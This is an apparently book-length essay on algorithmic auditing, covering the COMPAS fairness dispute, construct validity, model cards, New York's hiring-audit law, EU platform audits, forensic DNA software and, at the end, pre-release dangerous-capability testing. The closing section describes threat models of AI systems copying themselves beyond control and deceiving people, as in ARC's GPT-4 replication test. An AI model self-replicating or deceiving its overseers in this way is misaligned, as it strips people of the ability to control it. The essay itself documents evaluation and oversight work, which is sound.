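A designer can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false-positive rate to the white level, while also keeping PPV at the white level, would raise their false-negative rate to around 70%, so the score would miss most reoffenders in that group. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which is hard to defend in court.

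The choice affects sentencing. If a court detains every flagged defendant for 12 months and releases everyone else, people in group A who would not have reoffended spend an average of 5.2 months in detention, while those in group B spend 3.5. Chouldechova proved that when flagged defendants receive a harsher penalty than everyone else, the gap between the groups in average penalty among non-reoffenders equals the gap in their false-positive rates times the difference between the two penalties.

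At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Mullainathan was also one of the economists behind the "Emily" and "Lakisha" résumés. The theorem concerns three conditions on scores that state a probability, without any cut-off. Calibration within groups means, for example, that in each group about 70% of the people who score 70% reoffend. Balance for the negative class means that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for reoffenders.

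The three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect, meaning the available data determine exactly who will reoffend, or if the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If non-reoffenders have an average score of x and reoffenders have an average score of y, then p = py + (1−p)x, and therefore x/(1−y) = p/(1−p). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

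Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of judges would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

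### What the formulas leave out

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping propel research on algorithmic fairness. Much of that research proposed a definition of fairness and then an algorithm to satisfy it. Once researchers knew that reasonable definitions could conflict, some began to ask whether they were defining the right thing.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues, who were themselves invested in fairness research, argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that fairness is a property of a court system or a labour market, while a fairness metric describes only the model inside it. Computer scientists learn to treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. Selbst and colleagues described five "traps" that follow from this habit.

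The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that decides the outcome. A vendor of risk scores may guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some level at certain cut-offs, but judges follow the scores' recommendations only some of the time. If they override them more often for one group, the guarantee no longer holds for who goes to jail. ProPublica's error rates had the same limit, since they described scores and not judges' decisions.

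In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a concept that is partly about procedure. In American employment law, for example, checking the impact ratio against the 0.8 threshold is only a first step. The employer may then defend the test as related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant may answer that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. A program that keeps the ratio above 0.8 leaves out these later steps. Researchers also can't choose between conflicting definitions of fairness by mathematics alone, because the same kind of error has different consequences in different settings. A false positive in a résumé screen may waste one interview, while one in a bail decision can keep someone locked up.

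That difference also explains the portability trap, the mistake of reusing a solution in a setting it was not built for. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the same classification software can predict loan defaults or arrests. One well-regarded paper had described a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. Selbst and colleagues compare such tools to French generators that failed in West Africa because their engineers had not considered how villages shared and paid for electricity.

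The ripple-effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. A judge who sees a danger score at sentencing may give more weight to keeping dangerous people off the streets, which is only one of at least seven traditional reasons for punishment. In what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap, a team that starts from the software may never ask whether to build it at all.

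They propose drawing the system's boundary to include at least one social element as well as the technical ones. They concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, but they give no rule for deciding when a model of the judge, the court and the police is complete enough, and it is hard to see how they could. A later paper, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), extended this criticism to AI safety research.

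### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had said "reoffend" although their data recorded arrests. Chouldechova acknowledged this at the end of her paper. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to the FBI, so some people she counted as non-reoffenders had probably committed offences that nobody traced to them.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch five in six reoffenders from group A and two in three from group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, as in the worked example above, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. The formula still holds for the records. But the recorded "non-reoffenders" include 300 people in group A and 600 in group B who reoffended without being caught, so neither group's false-positive rate covers only people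 who did not reoffend.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which appeared at the FAccT conference in 2021, gave the field a vocabulary for this problem, taken from psychology, education and political science. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as the risk of reoffending, a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and those inferences rest on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers measure what they are said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects.

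| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the numbers look plausible? | COMPAS scores probably do, since they draw on theories of crime |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, and only the construct? | Arrest records omit undetected crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other, validated measures? | COMPAS would probably agree with other tools that use arrests, which proves little |
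| Discriminant validity | Does it track something else by accident? | Health-care costs partly reflect access to care |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | One teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
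| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers have lost their jobs over low scores |

The most persuasive example comes from health care. Some American hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions. Many used software that predicted future costs to choose the patients, assuming that the neediest would cost the most. But Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Researchers found the problem by comparing the software's scores with patients' actual health. A test of how accurately the software predicted costs would not have revealed it.

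No comparable check exists for COMPAS, because nobody has a complete record of crimes to compare with the arrests. ProPublica had counted new arrests partly because Northpointe's own guide defined the target as a new offence within two years. This was a fair test of the product, but like the score, it used arrests to stand for crimes. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that a tool built on arrests can only make racist policing worse. Chouldechova says more cautiously that her findings may mislead if police catch offenders from the two groups at different rates. The papers' figures better support Chouldechova's claim, because neither paper measures that difference in Broward County.

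Jacobs and Wallach argued that fairness is also a construct, and that people disagree about what it means. In their view, the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was about values, because predictive parity and error-rate balance measure different ideas of fairness. They added that when experts conduct this dispute in equations, the people whom the scores affect have little chance to take part.

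### Benchmarks for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to machine learning as a whole. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The rooms hold an arbitrary mix of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

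They criticised two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability: ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for understanding English. The tradition behind these benchmarks began in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted shared tests for practical tasks such as speech recognition, where a better score plainly meant a more useful product. It is less clear what a better score on "language understanding" means. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. None of the chosen tests covered pragmatics, the ways people convey more than their words literally mean. ImageNet took its categories from an existing English dictionary database. One analysis traced 45% of its pictures to the United States and 1% to China.

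An average score also does not show how serious an error is. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. A good average may also hide poor results for a minority, as *Gender Shades* had found with faces. Companies still used such scores in their marketing. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described a model's result on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI.

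Raji and colleagues say that the deep-learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. They want to keep benchmarks but tie each one to a specific task, and to investigate broader abilities by other means, including audits, deliberately difficult examples and results broken down by group. Their argument is about what a score can establish, so the much greater abilities of later models do not refute it. Researchers have since applied Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for instance, uses its categories to examine models that grade other models' answers.

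### Model cards and datasheets

Publishing a number with its context can help readers interpret it. Two proposals from 2018 took this approach, one for models and one for data.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page document. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results should cover each relevant group separately, as well as combinations of groups. To show why, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges saw that the company hired women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked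 in its factories.

One of their sample cards describes a classifier that rates online comments for "toxicity". The testers put different identity terms into the same sentence templates, much as the résumé researchers had swapped names. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", which matched users' complaints. The developers then worked on the bias, and by the fifth version performance was more even across the terms. According to the card's caveats, these artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments.

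*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics. Its questions cover why a dataset was created, what it contains, and how it was collected, processed, used, distributed and maintained. One question is whether the creators observed each fact directly or inferred it. For the Broward County data, an honest answer would be that people were recorded as having reoffended if they were arrested again.

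Gebru and colleagues tested the datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the others. After lawyers reviewed the draft, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. A datasheet thus depends heavily on the goodwill of the people filling it in. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model card is only as reliable as its creator's integrity, and recommend third-party audits alongside it.

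Both formats spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes the adoption of model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on model downloads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations not to register a training dataset without a datasheet. It is less clear whether the documents reach the people affected by a model's outputs. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than those people.

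### Public data and company partners

Fairness researchers could do most of this work without the risks that auditors took. Chouldechova did not need fake accounts or legal advice about scraping, because ProPublica had put its data online. Other researchers went on to use that data, known as COMPAS, as a standard test set. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) names it as one of the field's three most popular datasets, along with Adult, which records incomes from the US census, and German Credit, which describes loan applicants.

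Because the data were shared, researchers could quickly confirm that both sides in the COMPAS dispute had calculated correctly. A theorem can cover every score used on groups with unequal base rates, including scores nobody has audited. But data from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014 cannot show how a court uses risk scores today. An auditor of that court would need newer records, though an old dataset may be adequate for studying statistical disparity in general.

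Other researchers worked with companies or inside them. The model-card paper came mostly from researchers at Google, Wallach was at Microsoft, and several contributors to the datasheets project did much of their work there. They could test their questions on product teams and had a chance to change products before release. But they relied on what the company would share, and the training data for the toxicity classifier, for instance, was proprietary. The two communities still overlapped. Gebru and Raji both worked on model cards and on audits of commercial face analysis.

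### Whether metrics let companies off

Critics argued that fairness metrics let a company declare success and carry on as before. Selbst and colleagues borrowed the term "rhetorical closure" from the sociology of technology to describe people calling a problem solved and moving on. If engineers define fairness as something a computer can calculate, a system that passes the test counts as fair, whatever happens when a court uses it. Jacobs and Wallach feared that a "fair" label would encourage buyers to adopt systems without examining them. COMPAS gave the critics a strong example, because Northpointe answered the accusation of bias with a test that its scores already passed.

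Defenders of metrics can point out that the accusation itself relied on one, a disparity in false-positive rates, and that without metrics the toxicity developers could not have shown that their fifth version was better than their first. The impossibility results also make it harder for a company to claim that its product is simply fair, because anyone can now ask which definition it chose and how that choice disadvantages the other group. Selbst and colleagues asked researchers to recognise that different formulas solve different people's problems, not to give up mathematics. Chouldechova wrote that statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do, so abandoning them after bad publicity might leave defendants worse off.

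This answers the claim that metrics are useless, but a company can still pick its metric after seeing the results. A court could prevent that by choosing the measure and the acceptable gap before buying the software. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate that choice openly as a question of values, but neither their framework nor a model card gives a defendant any say in it.

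## Laws and standards make auditing a compliance duty, 2020 to 2026

### Audits before release

The best-known audits of the 2010s examined products that people were already using. In January 2020, Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that companies should also have a team separate from the engineers audit their systems before release. They borrowed the idea from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where internal auditors have long kept audit records.

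Their procedure has five stages. The auditors first write down what the system is for, which of the company's declared principles apply to it and whom it could harm. They then map the people who build the product and those it will affect. In the third stage they collect documents, including the model cards and datasheets that fairness researchers had proposed two years earlier. In the fourth they test the system, partly with inputs chosen to make it fail, and rank each possible failure by how likely and how severe it is. Finally, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage and recommend that the company repair the product or not release it.

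An internal team can see training data and early designs that outsiders can't, and it can act while changes are still easy to make. But the company may ignore its advice without anyone outside finding out. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and in 2022 two further papers called for outside oversight. *Outsider Oversight* proposed a board to accredit auditors and a national incident reporting system to help them choose their targets. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended laws requiring independent audits against defined standards, with the key findings made public.

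Lawmakers had little agreed auditing practice to draw on. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 practitioners and found that 62% used existing software toolkits but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, as cited in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Ojewale and colleagues also catalogued 390 audit tools. Many measured a system's performance, but far fewer helped people discover harms or press for changes afterwards.

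### What New York City requires

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, the first law to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

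The compulsory part of the audit is calculating an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio compares a group's selection rate (the share of its candidates the tool selects) with that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. That is below the four-fifths (0.8) benchmark, but the city sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes this ratio has complied and may keep using the tool.

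For tools that score applicants without selecting any, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity in interview rates, the outcome that matters most to applicants. At the invented retailer, 12% of the 1,200 male applicants and 7% of the 800 female applicants got interviews. If 600 of the men and 400 of the women scored above the median, that is half of each group, so the official impact ratio is 1.0 despite the gap in interviews.

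The rules also let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers do so:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 800 of 3,000 (27%) | 0.89 |

Employer A may publish the combined figure of 0.89, although women applying to it face a much larger disadvantage.

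The required calculation leaves out age and disability and does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, point out that the law explicitly demands only a disparity calculation, which most scholars consider inadequate on its own.

### Who complied

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer can properly consider itself exempt as long as human managers play the main role in the decision. State legislators have proposed bills that would close this gap and let rejected applicants sue both employers and the firms that sell the tools.

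*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how the law worked from a job-seeker's point of view. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the audit reports and candidate notices that the law requires employers to post. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

Some of the other 95% may have broken the law, but others may not use such tools or may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, and the study's title refers to this problem. The 155 students may also have overlooked reports on obscure pages, though reports that hard to find are of little use to applicants.

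In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the responsible city department had enforced Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's compliance reviews and its handling of complaints. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law remains in force, with penalties of $500 to $1,500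 per violation per day.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights and public health. (The phrase has a different meaning in the EU's rules for AI models.) Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. A separate article gives approved researchers access to platform data.

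Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the auditor gives one of three opinions on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform consulting services on the matters it audits.

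These safeguards leave the platform a good deal of control. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, note that the platform writes the first draft of the benchmarks the auditor will judge it by. If the auditor thinks a benchmark could be better, the rules direct the auditor towards a "positive with comments" opinion. A sentence added to the final rules also allows a platform's financial auditor to do this work. Terzis and colleagues expected the Big Four accounting firms to dominate. Their precedent is from 1868, when the founders of two of those firms helped write a British railway law requiring a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised. The firms went on to audit the railways.

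Albert (2025) read the reports from the first 19 audits for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that, as predicted, the Big Four dominated, with EY, Deloitte and KPMG carrying out 17 of the audits. On systemic risk, most auditors checked whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They rarely said whether the platform had judged the risk correctly. The law requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to carry one out. None said that a particular feature should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

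Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on its systemic-risk duties in the first round. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but could not produce the document. X also counted its policy of leaving borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people as a safeguard only. FTI objected that the policy could be a source of risk too.

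X declined to carry out the recommendations because the European Commission was already investigating the same duties and might reach different conclusions. It then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold an opinion on any duty under Commission investigation, because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. BDO followed this advice in the second round. This caution is reasonable, but it removes the audit where a regulator already suspects a problem. Albert concludes that the audits add little on systemic risk. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it periodically, so the change alone doesn't prove that X was seeking a more favorable opinion, but its refusal to act on the first audit makes that explanation more plausible.

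### How to read the published opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round. A single negative finding is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Of the opinions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative, down from 11% the year before.

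The percentages are also hard to interpret, because they give every obligation the same weight. Each platform must name a contact point for the authorities, which all 23 did satisfactorily, and this counts the same as a sound assessment of risks to elections. The hardest duty to meet was also fairly concrete. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to appeal, and 43% of the audit reports gave a negative opinion on this.

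Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second, but the second result depends heavily on the method of counting. In that round, Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article, so one serious fault could count several times. KPMG, one of the main firms carrying out these audits, describes the overall trend as "steady improvement", but a fall in negative opinions could reflect better platforms, more lenient auditors or more opinions withheld.

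Defenders of the system can fairly say that these reports reveal previously unpublished information, including faults that the platforms would have preferred to keep quiet, but few people can make use of them. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes many hundreds of repetitive pages. The 2026 reports had begun to appear by 1 December, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced an AI search tool to help people get through them.

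Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI, a company at the centre of frontier-risk evaluation, will therefore have to commission yearly audits of ChatGPT's effects on matters such as elections and children's safety, separately from any testing of its models for dangerous capabilities. Terzis and colleagues had already noticed how much the choice of auditor could affect what such an audit looks for. The law's list of risks is broad, and an organisation such as METR, which tests whether a model can copy itself to new servers, has different priorities from a firm that sells fairness checks.

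### Certifying a company and testing a product

Auditors can use standards to decide what to check when the law is vague, but the best-known AI standard applies to organisations rather than to the AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

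An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The body's auditors first review the organisation's documents, then use interviews and records to check that staff follow them. They return for regular surveillance visits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It is a partial step towards the accreditation that *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommended.

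A certificate of this kind covers how a company runs its affairs. To certify Employer A in the example above, the certifier would check that the company has a procedure for measuring bias, that somebody is responsible for it and that managers review the results. If the procedure produced a ratio of 0.67 and the managers recorded their reasons for accepting it, the company could keep its certificate. A product test would assess whether 0.67 was acceptable. Both checks are useful, because even a good test reveals little about next year's version of the product, and a management system is supposed to deal with such changes. But a buyer may see the certificate and assume that somebody has tested the product.

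The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain uses of AI, including hiring, as high-risk. It sets requirements for each high-risk system, on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and requires the provider to have a quality management system. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed standards for both through a joint committee. Once the Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's official journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no such presumption, because it was not designed around the Act's duties. The committee therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, and opened it to public comment in October 2025.

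The standards have run late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025, so that companies could prepare for high-risk rules due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even once the standards are finished, most providers of hiring tools may assess their own compliance. The Act requires assessment by an outside body only for some systems, and Lam and colleagues note that, unlike the New York law, the Act offers no guidelines on auditors' independence.

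### Audits that met the standard and missed its purpose

American crime laboratories are an example of what can happen when a technical standard does exist. When a DNA sample contains material from several people, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to assess whether a suspect is among them. The software produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA findings are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, a leading product, said in 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had figured in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

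Each laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework. One purpose of this audit is to establish limits, such as the number of contributors or the amount of DNA beyond which the results are unreliable. Judges excluded results in *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston* because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A national standard for such audits, ASB 018, appeared in 2020. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

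Jin and colleagues compared this standard with the only five audit reports they could find in a public repository, all for STRmix. They interpreted each requirement as generously as possible and concluded that all five could count as compliant. None of the reports had used the software's errors to set limits on the kinds of DNA sample it should analyse.

The tests also left out the people who operate the software. An analyst has to tell STRmix how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably. In one New York audit, users underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two of the other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the true number, which no analyst would know in a real case. The New York laboratory said a trained analyst would notice and correct certain false results, but it had not tested whether analysts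 do.

The laboratories rarely stated in advance what level of error they would accept. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked people to samples in up to 1.3% of comparisons and missed true contributors in up to 16%, and the state police said it had performed "as expected". For four-person mixtures, they used a single sample to test whether repeated runs gave consistent answers. Two reports carried the developer's copyright notice, and in one of them, according to its opening memo, the developer had supplied the audit's summary and data.

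The wording of the standard made this possible. The standard requires a laboratory to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong contributor count, and a laboratory can do either in a few sentences. It mentions finding the software's "limitations" but doesn't require anyone to write them down. Citing such an audit in court can amount to audit washing.

Jin and colleagues estimate that around 100 such reports exist, so the five they studied may not be typical. Three of the five came before the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as complying with it, so the reports can't show that laboratories lowered their efforts to match the text. They do show that the standard required little that laboratories were not already doing. Jin and colleagues suggest that standards writers work out the least an auditor could do to satisfy each requirement, and include people with opposing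 interests, such as defence lawyers, in the drafting.

### Which audits led to consequences

Birhane and colleagues compared audits by what happened afterwards and rated journalism the most effective field. Reporting by ProPublica and the Markup contributed to a US Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. It also helped end the use of a liver-transplant algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Civil-society groups often won their results in court. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order stopping cuts to disability support that an algorithm had calculated. The British data-protection regulator could impose penalties directly, and fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

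The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and those of consultancies' audits were clearer in only a few cases. ORCAA audited the hiring-software firm HireVue, which paid for the audit and set its scope. HireVue later dropped facial analysis from its product, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

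This comparison is a little unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues compare two of the most prominent investigative newsrooms with hundreds of academic studies, most of which nobody would expect to be famous, and they acknowledge that academic work can take years to have an effect. Their more useful finding is that audits had more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands, and when somebody had the power to act on them. Neither the timing of an audit nor the type of auditor seemed to decide the outcome. The researchers class the "independent" auditors under the Digital Services Act as internal auditors, because the platform hires them.

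### Whether compulsory audits entrench the companies

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, argued in its 2023 report *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* that audits should not be the main policy response to harmful AI, because they strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. An audit tends to treat harm as a technical fault that the company can fix, and so leaves out the question of whether the product should be sold at all. The company controls the data and has much influence over the method, while outsiders with far fewer resources have to find the evidence against it. The largest companies can afford compliance most easily, and some sell auditing tools themselves. AI Now prefers rules that put the burden of proof on companies or ban certain uses.

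Much of this fits the European platform audits, in which the company drafts the benchmarks and chooses the auditor. It fits *Gender Shades* less well, because that audit helped campaigners who wanted to keep face recognition away from the police. The further claim that audits crowd out stronger measures is harder to support, because the EU passed the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, two years after adopting compulsory platform audits.

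Lam and colleagues argue instead for routine audits against published criteria. Large organisations may run hundreds of algorithms, and journalists will never investigate more than a few. Routine audits could cover many more, provided each criterion is clear enough for an auditor to say whether the company has met it. Readers could then compare audits and see what each auditor had checked. Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify the company's own tests, partly for efficiency and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of their own work. They concede that having auditors run the tests gives better protection against rubber-stamping.

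Their criteria for New York go beyond the legal minimum. Besides checking the impact ratio, the auditor asks who in the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. In one example, a hiring tool lists candidates over several pages, and recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page. A risk assessment should reveal this problem, which the city's calculation could miss, and the auditor can then ask whether the company's ratio reflects who appears on that page.

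This is a good answer to the vagueness of ASB 018, though it comes from staff of BABL AI, which sells such audits. It does less to address conflicts of interest. Even excellent criteria don't help if an employer decides that the law doesn't apply to it, or if a company can replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes. Lam and colleagues list possible safeguards, including legal liability for auditors who give false assurance and government selection of the auditor, which would have prevented X from choosing FTI's replacement.

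## AI companies invite outside testers for dangerous capabilities, 2022 to 2025

### Testing for a harm nobody has seen

The frontier-risk evaluators who started work in 2022 wanted to know whether a model that nobody outside its developer had used could contribute to a disaster that had never happened, such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system spreading copies of itself beyond anyone's control. Auditors under New York's hiring law work from records of people a tool has already scored, but these evaluators had no comparable records.

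Failing to detect a dangerous model could also be very expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a model costs $100 million, that releasing a dangerous one costs $200 billion, and that delay would prevent the whole loss. Delay is then cheaper whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 2,000 ($100 million divided by $200 billion). If a test leaves a 1% chance of danger, that is twenty times the break-even point. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities with much precision, but the difference in costs explains why evaluators worry far more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. The company pays for the delay, while most of the loss from a disaster would fall on other people, which is a good reason not to leave the testing entirely to the company.

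If a single release could cause the harm, evaluators have to test the model before release. Auditors in the 2010s could test a service as ordinary users or customers, but the public can't use an unreleased model, so evaluators need an invitation from the company.

### GPT-4 and the Alignment Research Center

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, about seven months before the public could use it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including fairness, law, cybersecurity and biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the way it recruited them probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

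One of the invited groups was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit. The team, which became METR at the end of 2023, tested whether GPT-4 could "autonomously replicate", meaning acquire resources and set up copies of itself without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative and reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

ARC had access to several early versions but could not fine-tune them. It never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better in some relevant ways, so its conclusion strictly applied only to models the public never got. The test, which OpenAI could reasonably call preliminary, still set the pattern for later tests, in which a non-profit tests a model before release, by invitation, and the company reports the result in its own document.

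### A programme for extreme risks

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a general programme for this kind of test. Many of its 21 co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose models they wanted tested, and the others included staff of ARC.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines an extreme risk by its scale, for example tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of society such as a war between states. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause such harm or help someone else to. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully of its own accord. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition,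 building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", the ability that ARC had looked for in GPT-4.

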